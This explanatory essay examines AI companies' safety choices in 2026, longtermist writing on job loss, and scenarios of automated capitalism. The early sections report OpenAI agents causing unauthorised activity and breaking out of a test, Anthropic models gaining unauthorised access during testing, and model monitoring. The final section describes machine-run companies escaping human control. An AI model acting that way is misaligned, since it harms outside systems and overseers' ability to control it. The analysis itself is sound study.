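Containing and monitoring a model that may act against its makers is a central part of long-term safety work, and by August 2026 OpenAI had much more immediate reasons to invest in it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes how OpenAI's models had already harmed another company and lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An owner with no interest in the far future would still want to prevent another such incident.

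Staff were another reason for OpenAI to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people in senior safety and ethics roles who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more researchers would have left without a pause. Employees can therefore give a company a commercial reason to be cautious, because it cannot build models without them.

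Anthropic took the opposite position. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, but on 14 August it argued that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were expected to list their shares at the time, so if pressure to impress investors had decided the matter, both might have been expected to keep going. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or a different view of the risk, and outsiders cannot tell which.

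### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and chose not to sell it to the general public. Anthropic gave access to about 50 companies and other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

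Most of the harm from a wider release would have fallen on outsiders, the people and businesses whose systems attackers broke into, so a company that cared only about sales would have had less reason to hold back. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it gave up.

Limiting the release to 50 organisations also had commercial advantages. Several of them were among the world's largest buyers of AI, and the announcement presented Anthropic as both highly capable and careful. Serving so few organisations also took fewer chips than serving everyone, which helped because Anthropic's customers already wanted more compute than it had. These advantages make the release a weak test of whether Anthropic would accept a real loss for safety, though they don't prove that it acted for commercial reasons.

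In June, Anthropic had to take two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable. Anthropic called the problem minor, argued that rivals' models could do the same, and sent senior staff to Washington to oppose the order. Dozens of security executives defended the capability as normal for a model that writes secure code.

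Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its warning is a case of an investor prompting more caution, at least for a time. Amazon's motives are disputed because it also sells competing models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions of dollars. If he is right, the threat of government action can give companies a financial reason to be careful.

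### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic risked losing the Pentagon as a customer in a dispute over the use of its models. The company had a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Dario Amodei announced the refusal in late February and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

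The government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March it also declared the company a risk to the defence supply chain, which threatened its sales to military contractors. By June, according to Roytburg, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic. As the third premise predicts, a rival was ready to take the business. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed, although it said its terms contained similar limits.

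The lost contract was worth $100 million a year, about 2 percent of Anthropic's estimated 2025 revenue. But in the company's legal challenge to the government, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, warned that the government's measures could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but no published figures isolate that effect. The refusal also attracted customers, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. But Anthropic could not have counted on this when it refused, and given what it knew then, refusing was the largest commercial risk in any of these cases.

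Concern for its reputation could explain part of Anthropic's decision, since giving in would have upset employees and customers who had chosen the company for its principles. It doesn't as easily explain the whole decision, because the government had threatened to punish the company and then did so. Three days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development when its safeguards were not ready, a promise that competition had made expensive. That same week it kept its commitment in the Pentagon dispute, despite considerable risk.

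### Long-term concern or prudent business

In most of these cases, companies were careful when the danger was near and people could easily trace the harm to them. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and criminals could have used Mythos within weeks of a wider release. The Superalignment team's research, by contrast, would probably not have prevented any accident in 2024, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have noticed that the team was short of chips. This is what one would expect if companies pay for safety when neglecting it would soon hurt them.

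Someone who cared only about the long-term future might also have paused in 2026, because a model escaping a test now suggests that more capable models could be dangerous later. The measures that went beyond preventing a repeat are therefore better evidence of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold to collect evidence about its models' behaviour as well as to improve security. It also prioritised safety and alignment work when it moved its research to more secure systems. These choices suggest that long-term concern played some part, but ordinary prudence still explains most of what OpenAI did, since it resumed training quickly and had good business reasons for nearly every safeguard.

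The Pentagon dispute fits neither pattern well. Anthropic took a large risk without any accident to prompt it, but the dispute was about how the government could use existing models. It shows that a frontier developer can put a principle ahead of revenue, though not that it would do the same for research that might matter in ten years.

Superalignment is the only one of these cases that was squarely about long-term safety research, and OpenAI put commercial priorities ahead of it. This result is important, but it concerns one team at one company in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI was also much poorer then, and fewer people believed its models could be dangerous. There is no comparable account of how Anthropic or Google DeepMind handled a request for long-term research that conflicted with a product.

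The restraints also don't show how a company would behave if caution threatened its place in the market. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and its products stayed on sale. The company seems to doubt that voluntary restraint can go much further. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers and for government measures that "shift incentives", which would be unnecessary if present incentives already rewarded enough caution.

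The public record is also uneven. Companies announce their own pauses, but a refused request for chips becomes known only if someone inside talks. Former staff may overstate how much their projects mattered, or not know why executives said no. OpenAI's new monitoring is therefore a better test than another announced pause. It uses compute every day, customers cannot see it, and the company could reduce it without telling anyone. If OpenAI keeps paying for it after a long period without incidents, while rivals spend less, caution after a scandal will no longer be enough to explain the spending.

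## Whether longtermists have addressed the loss of jobs

None of the precautions that OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026 protects anyone's job. Replacing human workers is part of what these companies sell, and critics say longtermists have neglected the consequences. They may mean that longtermists have not written about job loss, that longtermists have written about it but rank it low, or that warnings about extinction have drawn attention and money away from it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because longtermists could have written a lot about jobs and still spend almost nothing on them, or could rank jobs low without taking anything from the people who work on the problem.

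### What longtermists have written about work

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to spread the fear of uncontrolled AI, also describes what cheap machine labour could do to wages. Bostrom compares workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced the horses. Their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Technology has so far raised human wages on the whole, because it has mostly made workers more productive. But if cheap machines could do most human work, Bostrom argues, wages would fall below what a person needs to live on, and workers would face "starvation and death". Some people might keep their jobs because customers prefer human work, but Bostrom thinks it is unclear how common that preference would be.

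According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to the same chapter, Bostrom says that if machines were cheap, spread quickly and faced little regulation, the owners of capital would receive all the income and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, later proposed a way to arrange some of this redistribution in advance. AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Job loss is the first of the paper's four reasons for the proposal. The money could pay for retraining, or for useful activities that no market rewards, such as community service. The share a company gave away would rise with its profits as a proportion of gross world product,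 the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Portion of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion. It gives away 1 percent of its profits between $0.268 trillion and $2.68 trillion, which is about $24 billion, and 20 percent of the $2.32 trillion above that, which is $464 billion. The total of $488 billion is just under a tenth of its profits.

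Signing such a promise costs little because the windfall is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost at about $649 million in today's money for a company that has a 1 percent chance of earning these profits by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year. They accept that taxes might work better, but they think that persuading a few companies is easier than winning a political majority, and that the clause could send money across borders.

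The clause would do little for people who lose their jobs before profits become that large. Suppose Anthropic made $200 billion in profit in 2030, near the top of what PitchBook's estimates allow, in a world economy of $140 trillion. It would owe 1 percent of the $60 billion above the threshold, or $600 million, 0.3 percent of its profits. No frontier developer appears to have signed the clause. OpenAI capped investors' returns for a similar purpose but later removed the cap.

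Longtermist institutions have also supported research on the economics of automation. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published the first version of Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, in 2020, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published the review in 2026. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth, but that wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a smaller share of a much larger economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes later work by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on the scenario.

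Sam Manning of GovAI, which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, worked with Tomás Aguirre to study how well Americans could cope with losing their jobs to AI. They considered people's savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets, and estimated in January 2026 that about 6.1 million workers, mostly women in clerical and administrative jobs, were both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on existential risk, has published a guide on how not to lose one's job to AI.

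Longtermists have written about job loss, but much of this work is about who will own the machines and hold power, and less of it is about workers' lives. O'Keefe and colleagues value payments to displaced workers partly because people who keep their standard of living "may be less likely to initiate a destabilizing response". Researchers at Forethought, another organisation with longtermist roots, worried in 2025 that a leader with AI soldiers and officials could seize power without needing people's cooperation. These concerns are serious, but a clerk who loses a job at 50 also needs retraining that leads somewhere, an income in the meantime and some say in how employers introduce AI. Apart from Manning and Aguirre's study, this literature contains little about such needs.

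### Why longtermists rank job loss below extinction

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), one of the best-known longtermist books, mentions mass unemployment among the serious concerns about AI but sets it aside because the book is about existential risk.

1. An existential catastrophe would do far more harm than mass unemployment.
2. Societies can recover from mass unemployment, but not from an existential catastrophe.
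3. Fewer people work on preventing existential catastrophe, so one more person or dollar makes a bigger difference there.

The premise about scale does not depend on future people if the risk is high enough. With about 8 billion people alive today, a project that lowers the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million of them on average, and few employment programmes could do as much good. If the project lowers the probability by only one in a million, the average falls to 8,000, and the case for putting extinction ahead of job losses depends much more on future people.

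People disagree about how high the risk is. One leading argument for a high figure is that AI systems with a wide range of goals would seek power, because power helps achieve almost any goal. Thorstad answers that money is also useful for many purposes, but most people would not rob a bank to get it because they care about other things too. To threaten humanity, an AI system would have to seek power even if that meant permanently disempowering everyone. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show that AI systems would do this. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 went well beyond what their makers intended, but nowhere near that far. Thorstad's objection does not cover catastrophes that people might deliberately cause with AI.

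Longtermists commonly distinguish risks that allow recovery from those that do not. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic rather than existential if it affects around a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and they give mass unemployment as an example. The Great Depression fits this description. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but within ten years employers were short of staff.

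That recovery happened because employers needed people again. If AI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, there might be no recovery, as there was none for Bostrom's horses. The premise that job losses are not permanent is therefore weakest for the kind of AI that longtermists expect.

The premise about neglect is stronger for ordinary job losses than for those that advanced AI could cause. Governments run unemployment insurance, trade unions defend jobs, and many prominent economists study automation, while far fewer people study how to detect a deceptive AI model. But these institutions mostly prepare for ordinary job losses. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told the journalist Sharon Goldman that most governments still treat AI as a technology problem "when it's actually a structural economic shift" (Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence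 is so big*). A longtermist who expects AI to match human workers within ten years should conclude that preparing for the resulting job losses is neglected too, since hardly anyone is doing it.

### Job loss as part of an existential risk

Whether job loss can be an existential risk depends partly on how suddenly a catastrophe has to happen. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that are bad together. An AI takeover fits this definition, but an economy that fails over thirty years does not. Kasirzadeh calls sudden risks decisive and contrasts them with accumulative risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

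Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new jobs have appeared because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and governments watch everyone. Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that must support millions of unemployed people has less money to repair its power grid, and citizens who no longer trust the news are less likely to agree on what to do.

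The scenario shows how job loss could contribute to a permanent catastrophe, but not how likely this is. Kasirzadeh does not say where the threshold for collapse lies, and accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. Societies also respond to problems as they build up, and a government that sees unemployment reach 15 percent has strong reasons to act before it reaches 40 percent.

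Longtermists can accept accumulative risk without giving up their method. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one, such as a war between great powers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the idea to existing AI systems, and observes that researchers on existential risk had rarely, if ever, discussed them. If, for illustration, mass unemployment raised the probability of an existential catastrophe from 10 to 11 percent, preventing it would be worth as much, by longtermist standards, as removing a tenth of the original risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure, so the evidence does not support a confident ranking in either direction.

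### The case for making work a safety issue

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety researchers concentrate on misuse and existential risk and give too little attention to people's livelihoods. They cite a study which found that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for creating images fell by 17 percent after AI image generators arrived. These figures cover freelance work, which clients can stop buying at short notice, so they may be a poor guide to ordinary employment.

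They worry about more than unemployment. Companies are moving quickly from tools that assist workers to tools that replace them, and the gains go mostly to highly skilled people and the owners of capital. They want governments to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, and AI companies to pay royalties to the writers and artists whose work trains their models. They also ask AI researchers to consider the effects on jobs when building automated systems.

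Hazra and colleagues support the charge of neglect by describing what safety researchers study, but they do not count papers. Strauss and colleagues sorted safety and reliability research into eight categories, none of them for employment. This fits the charge, although the papers on policy may include some on jobs. It is less clear why safety researchers should take on problems that labour economists and trade unions understand better. Safety researchers could probably contribute most through design, for example by building a system that helps a nurse make a decision but leaves the nurse in charge of the decision.

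Hazra and colleagues respond to people who want AI safety to deal only with catastrophes by citing Kasirzadeh's argument that economic decline can lead to one. They add that human judgements about distant catastrophes may be biased and poorly founded. This is a good reason not to devote all effort to preventing extinction, but forecasts of how AI will affect employment are not much more reliable.

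### Critics who reject the ranking

The philosopher Alice Crary objects to the method behind the ranking. Since 2021 she has argued that effective altruists favour actions whose effects they can measure individually, and so overlook the political and economic institutions that cause much of the suffering. Applied to jobs, her objection is that how much good another dollar does for displaced workers is the wrong question, because their situation depends on who owns the companies and who can bargain with them.

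In a harsher critique, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies that includes longtermism, and trace those ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that companies use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability, while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a related objection from the perspective of poorer countries, that wealthy people in the global North are trying to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

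Longtermists can reply that an idea's history does not determine whether it is true, and that an existential catastrophe would kill poor people too. Their reply to Crary is weaker. The Windfall Clause addresses who receives the profits from AI, so longtermists have not ignored economic institutions. But it depends on companies voluntarily promising to share those profits and gives workers no power to demand anything.

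Differences in values may also explain less of the dispute than these critics suggest. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk and 120 about employment, and compared the optimistic ones with the pessimistic ones. On both subjects, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the economy would adjust without new policies and whether the gains would go to a few people. They also differed over values, such as how much stability is worth giving up for a better future.

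If longtermists and their critics disagree for similar reasons, evidence about employment could change how they rank extinction against job loss. But Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests and compared optimists with pessimists on each subject. They did not compare people who put extinction first with people who put jobs first, whose values may differ more.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

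*Big bang, low bar* replies to the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Many critics share the editors' assumption that attention is limited and that each warning about extinction therefore reduces concern for present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content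 but not style. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's ability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did. Whatever they had read, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and job losses were among their most pressing concerns.

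In the second experiment, however, the headlines about extinction lowered participants' rating of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about jobs. They cannot show the effect of years of such headlines, or how ministers and foundations choose their priorities. Unlike survey respondents, who can worry more about everything at once, a minister with one summit to organise has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'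 attention.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the clearest example of such a choice. It concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. In an open letter, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The US Senate's nine AI forums, however, included one on the workforce, held on the summit's opening day, and another on doomsday scenarios. Soribel Feliz, then a Senate adviser, told Goldman that people at these forums had already proposed most of the ideas now in circulation about sharing AI's benefits. Feliz thinks the missing step is "building real mechanisms to achieve them". Politicians' failure to act seems to have hurt American workers more than a lack of attention has.

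There is little evidence that longtermists have diverted money from workers. Foundations that fund work on AI risk would otherwise probably have spent the money on their other main causes, such as malaria and animal welfare, rather than on retraining American clerks. Their grants could still have a large indirect effect by attracting talented economists who would otherwise have studied employment, but nobody appears to have measured this.

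### What Anthropic's chief executive predicts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He said that AI companies had a duty to be honest about this, and floated a tax on the use of AI models that would take perhaps 3 percent of a company's revenue. The tax would start long before a windfall. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would pay about $2 billion a year, or about $330 for each of the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable, which would not come close to replacing their wages.

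Such a warning is also good advertising, because it presents the product to employers and investors as able to replace expensive workers. But it makes taxes and regulation more likely, and a company interested only in sales could have promised that AI would make everyone more productive. The warning shows that people worried about the far future can speak prominently about jobs, though Anthropic has kept building the models that Amodei expects to replace workers.

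US employment figures do not yet show the disruption Amodei predicted. HRD America reports that the November 2026 figures show 4.0 percent unemployment, stalled hiring and a loss of 6,000 jobs. According to *Fortune*, Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. The count leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI, and may include layoffs that managers blamed on AI to sound modern. Goldman Sachs thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the earlier trend. Amodei's five-year prediction runs until 2030, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

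### OpenAI's plan for displaced workers

OpenAI published a 13-page set of proposals in April 2026. The proposals include a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth of AI, and incentives for companies to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also suggested a four-day week without a pay cut, higher taxes on capital gains and corporate profits, benefits that people keep when they change jobs, and help for displaced workers to move into fields such as health care and education. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000.

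Some of these measures, especially higher taxes on profits, would cost OpenAI money if governments adopted them. Critics doubted that the company would fight for them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the document "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", because such large changes need political support that OpenAI was not building. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it more concrete than the company's earlier documents, but told Goldman that OpenAI executives were linked to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes politicians who support AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the fund's largest donor. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes another critic who puts the leadership's spending on such campaigns at tens of millions of dollars, hundreds of times the largest research grant.

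Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who led a group that suggested many of the proposals, replied that scepticism was reasonable. He agreed that the company would have to do much more, but said it had "to start with something".

Mowshowitz also argues that several proposals would not work. He says a government deep in debt gains little from a wealth fund when it can simply tax, and he sees no reason to think that support for displaced workers could be temporary if AI keeps improving. His main complaint is that OpenAI presents superintelligence as a problem of jobs and redistribution when the greater danger is losing control of it. In effect, he is saying that the focus on jobs distracts from long-term risk, which reverses the usual charge. A company that wants to avoid limits on what it builds may prefer to debate how to share the proceeds.

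### Research by companies that profit from automation

Developers can see which tasks people give to their models, so they have information about automation that nobody else has. Anthropic began publishing such data in February 2025, when it classified 57 percent of use as augmentation, in which people work with the model, and 43 percent as automation, in which they hand over the task. In September 2025 it reported that businesses using its models through their own software were automating tasks in 77 percent of cases. Its decision to publish that figure suggests that it was not only trying to reassure the public.

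The figures still measure tasks rather than what happens to workers. If an accountant hands a spreadsheet to Claude, the usage data look the same whether the accountant then goes home early, takes on more clients or loses the job. Finding out which happened requires payroll records and interviews with workers, which Anthropic's customers may not want to provide.

*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harm, citing four people familiar with the matter. One departing economist had told colleagues that the research team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

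Evidence from medicine suggests that funding can affect research even if nobody falsifies anything. A 2017 Cochrane review found that studies of drugs and medical devices were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results if the manufacturer had sponsored them. The direction of any bias in research funded by AI companies is hard to predict, because exaggerating job losses makes their products look powerful, while playing them down helps to keep regulators away. Mowshowitz thinks that people funded by a frontier developer cannot be fully objective, however hard they try, but he is less worried about Anthropic's own research institute because its work would not otherwise exist.

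A company that profits from replacing workers can produce useful research on job losses, but it is a poor judge of which results the public should see. Outside economists with access to the company's usage records and a guaranteed right to publish could check its findings and link the records to later changes in workers' pay.

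## Automated capitalism: an economy that no longer needs human workers

Automated capitalism is a profit-driven economy in which machines do most of the work, and perhaps most of the managing and buying, so employers might never need workers again. No country is close to this today, but several groups of writers who otherwise agree on little think that the pursuit of profit could lead there, and that most people would then have nothing to sell.

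Their accounts describe different points along the way, which fall into three stages.

| Stage | Who works | Who manages | Who buys | Harm that can begin here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labour | Mostly machines | People | People | People without property lose their income, and governments lose a reason to invest in them |
| Machine management | Mostly machines | Mostly machines | People | Owners and regulators no longer understand what companies are doing |
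| Machine trade | Mostly machines | Mostly machines | Mostly other machines | Companies no longer need human customers, and may use up land, energy and water that people need |

An economy could go through these stages unevenly, for example with software running and supplying most factories while hospitals still employ nurses. But the order of the stages affects how bad things can get. People can become poor once machines do the work, but companies that still sell mainly to people have a reason to keep their customers alive.

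### When machines make workers poorer or richer

Economists use "capital" to mean tools, buildings, computers and everything else productive except labour. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive. Whether this share falls as capital accumulates depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and companies respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

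If the elasticity stays constant and technology does not otherwise change, the labour share is

1 ÷ (1 + *R* × *g*^((σ−1)/σ))

where *R* is capital's income divided by labour's at the start, *g* is the multiple by which capital per worker grows, and σ is the elasticity. With capital at 40 percent of income, *R* is 40/60, or about 0.67. Now let capital per worker rise a hundredfold:

- If σ = 2, then 100^(1/2) = 10, and the labour share falls from 60 percent to 1 ÷ (1 + 6.7), or about 13 percent.
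- If σ = 0.5, then 100^(−1) = 0.01, and the labour share rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.0067), or about 99 percent.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, it would stay at 60 percent.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use hammers to explain the difference between capital that needs workers and capital that doesn't. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so when hammers are plentiful, they become cheap and hands become valuable. But if hammers could swing themselves, extra ones would stay useful, and their owners would collect a growing share of income.

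Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. In the model behind the formula, wages rise about 4.6-fold when the elasticity is 2 and only about 2.7-fold when it is 0.5, because the economy grows far more in the first case. But wages can fall if machines also learn to do tasks that only people could do before. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) shows a simplified path, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages climb for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

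### What economists dispute

Most evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They accept that this was true in the past but expect advanced AI and robots to change it, since people would no longer be the bottleneck. Past estimates can't be used to test this prediction, because they come from economies in which every machine needed someone to direct it.

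The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that AI may plausibly raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60 or 70 percent, but that he does not find it plausible that labour's share will fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, leaving humans without even a comparative advantage in any of them, or capital would have to grow faster than labour forever. Capital can do so only if the return on new machines is always high enough to cover their wear and give people a reason to save.

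In the same model, the outcome depends heavily on that return. In one example, the elasticity is still 2 and a dollar of machinery initially earns 12 cents a year. Savers want 4 cents a year for waiting and the machinery loses 5 cents of value, so nobody adds machines once the return has fallen to 9 cents. By then capital per worker has roughly tripled, rather than risen a hundredfold, and the labour share settles at about 47 percent.

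If AI instead lifted the starting return to 30 cents, the return would never fall below 12 cents, so investment would never stop and the labour share would approach zero. But Albrecht points out that fast progress also makes machines obsolete. If machines lost 25 cents per dollar of their value each year, investment would stop after capital per worker had grown by only about 12 percent.

Some tasks may stay human because customers want a person to do them. For example, most parents would probably prefer a human teacher. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that this preference is useless without money. Parents who have lost their wages cannot afford a teacher, and a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for one. This argument holds only if most people's incomes have already collapsed. While owners of capital and remaining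 workers have plenty to spend, they may well spend it on other people's time.

The dispute over whether the labour share reaches zero matters less for politics than for economic theory, because a government that gets 95 percent of its revenue from machines and their owners would have nearly the same incentives as one that gets all its revenue from them.

### Who would own the machines

Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, are mainly concerned with inequality once machines do the work. They revisit Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital raised wages and so counteracted this tendency, but will be right once capital no longer needs labour.

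The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital, incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth is now. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

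Many other families' main asset is a house, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little value from automation because robot factories have no use for ordinary homes. They suggest that the income Gini coefficient could reach about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would keep growing if the rich earned higher returns than everyone else, and private companies make this more likely. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel. Ordinary investors could not buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market, for example, until the company was worth well over $1 trillion.

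Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes cheap labour more productive, which helps much less if nobody needs the labour. Trammell and Patel note that countries with natural resources that an automated economy needs may still be able to catch up somewhat.

All of this could happen with people still in full control of the economy, though very few of them, even if machines managed nothing and disobeyed no one.

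### Companies that trade with one another

A more extreme danger arises when machine-run companies no longer need human workers, managers or customers. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagine idealistic founders trying to make finance or manufacturing more efficient by setting up autonomous corporations, which run without people. The companies later move into mining, oil and forestry, and supply each other with raw materials.

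Critch and Krueger call an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming bleak, but not yet a threat to human survival. It becomes a threat when some group of companies can sustain and expand itself without people, because humanity then has nothing to bargain with. If that economy ignored people's need for clean air, water and food, its waste or its use of resources could kill them. No person or company would have decided to build this economy as a whole, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

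Critch later told the story in more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, written with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. The story goes as follows.

1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that makes more profitable decisions than human managers do.
2. Companies that do not use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.
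3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
4. They replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people a wealth of cheap goods.
5. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. Courts see no harm, because prices are low.
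6. People eventually realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, but by then depend on them too much to shut them down.
7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter ones have to relax their rules or decline. In the fastest version, automated organisations build free houses for people, who are delighted. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Stopping one company would only let another take its place, much as a rival can overtake a careful team in the race model.

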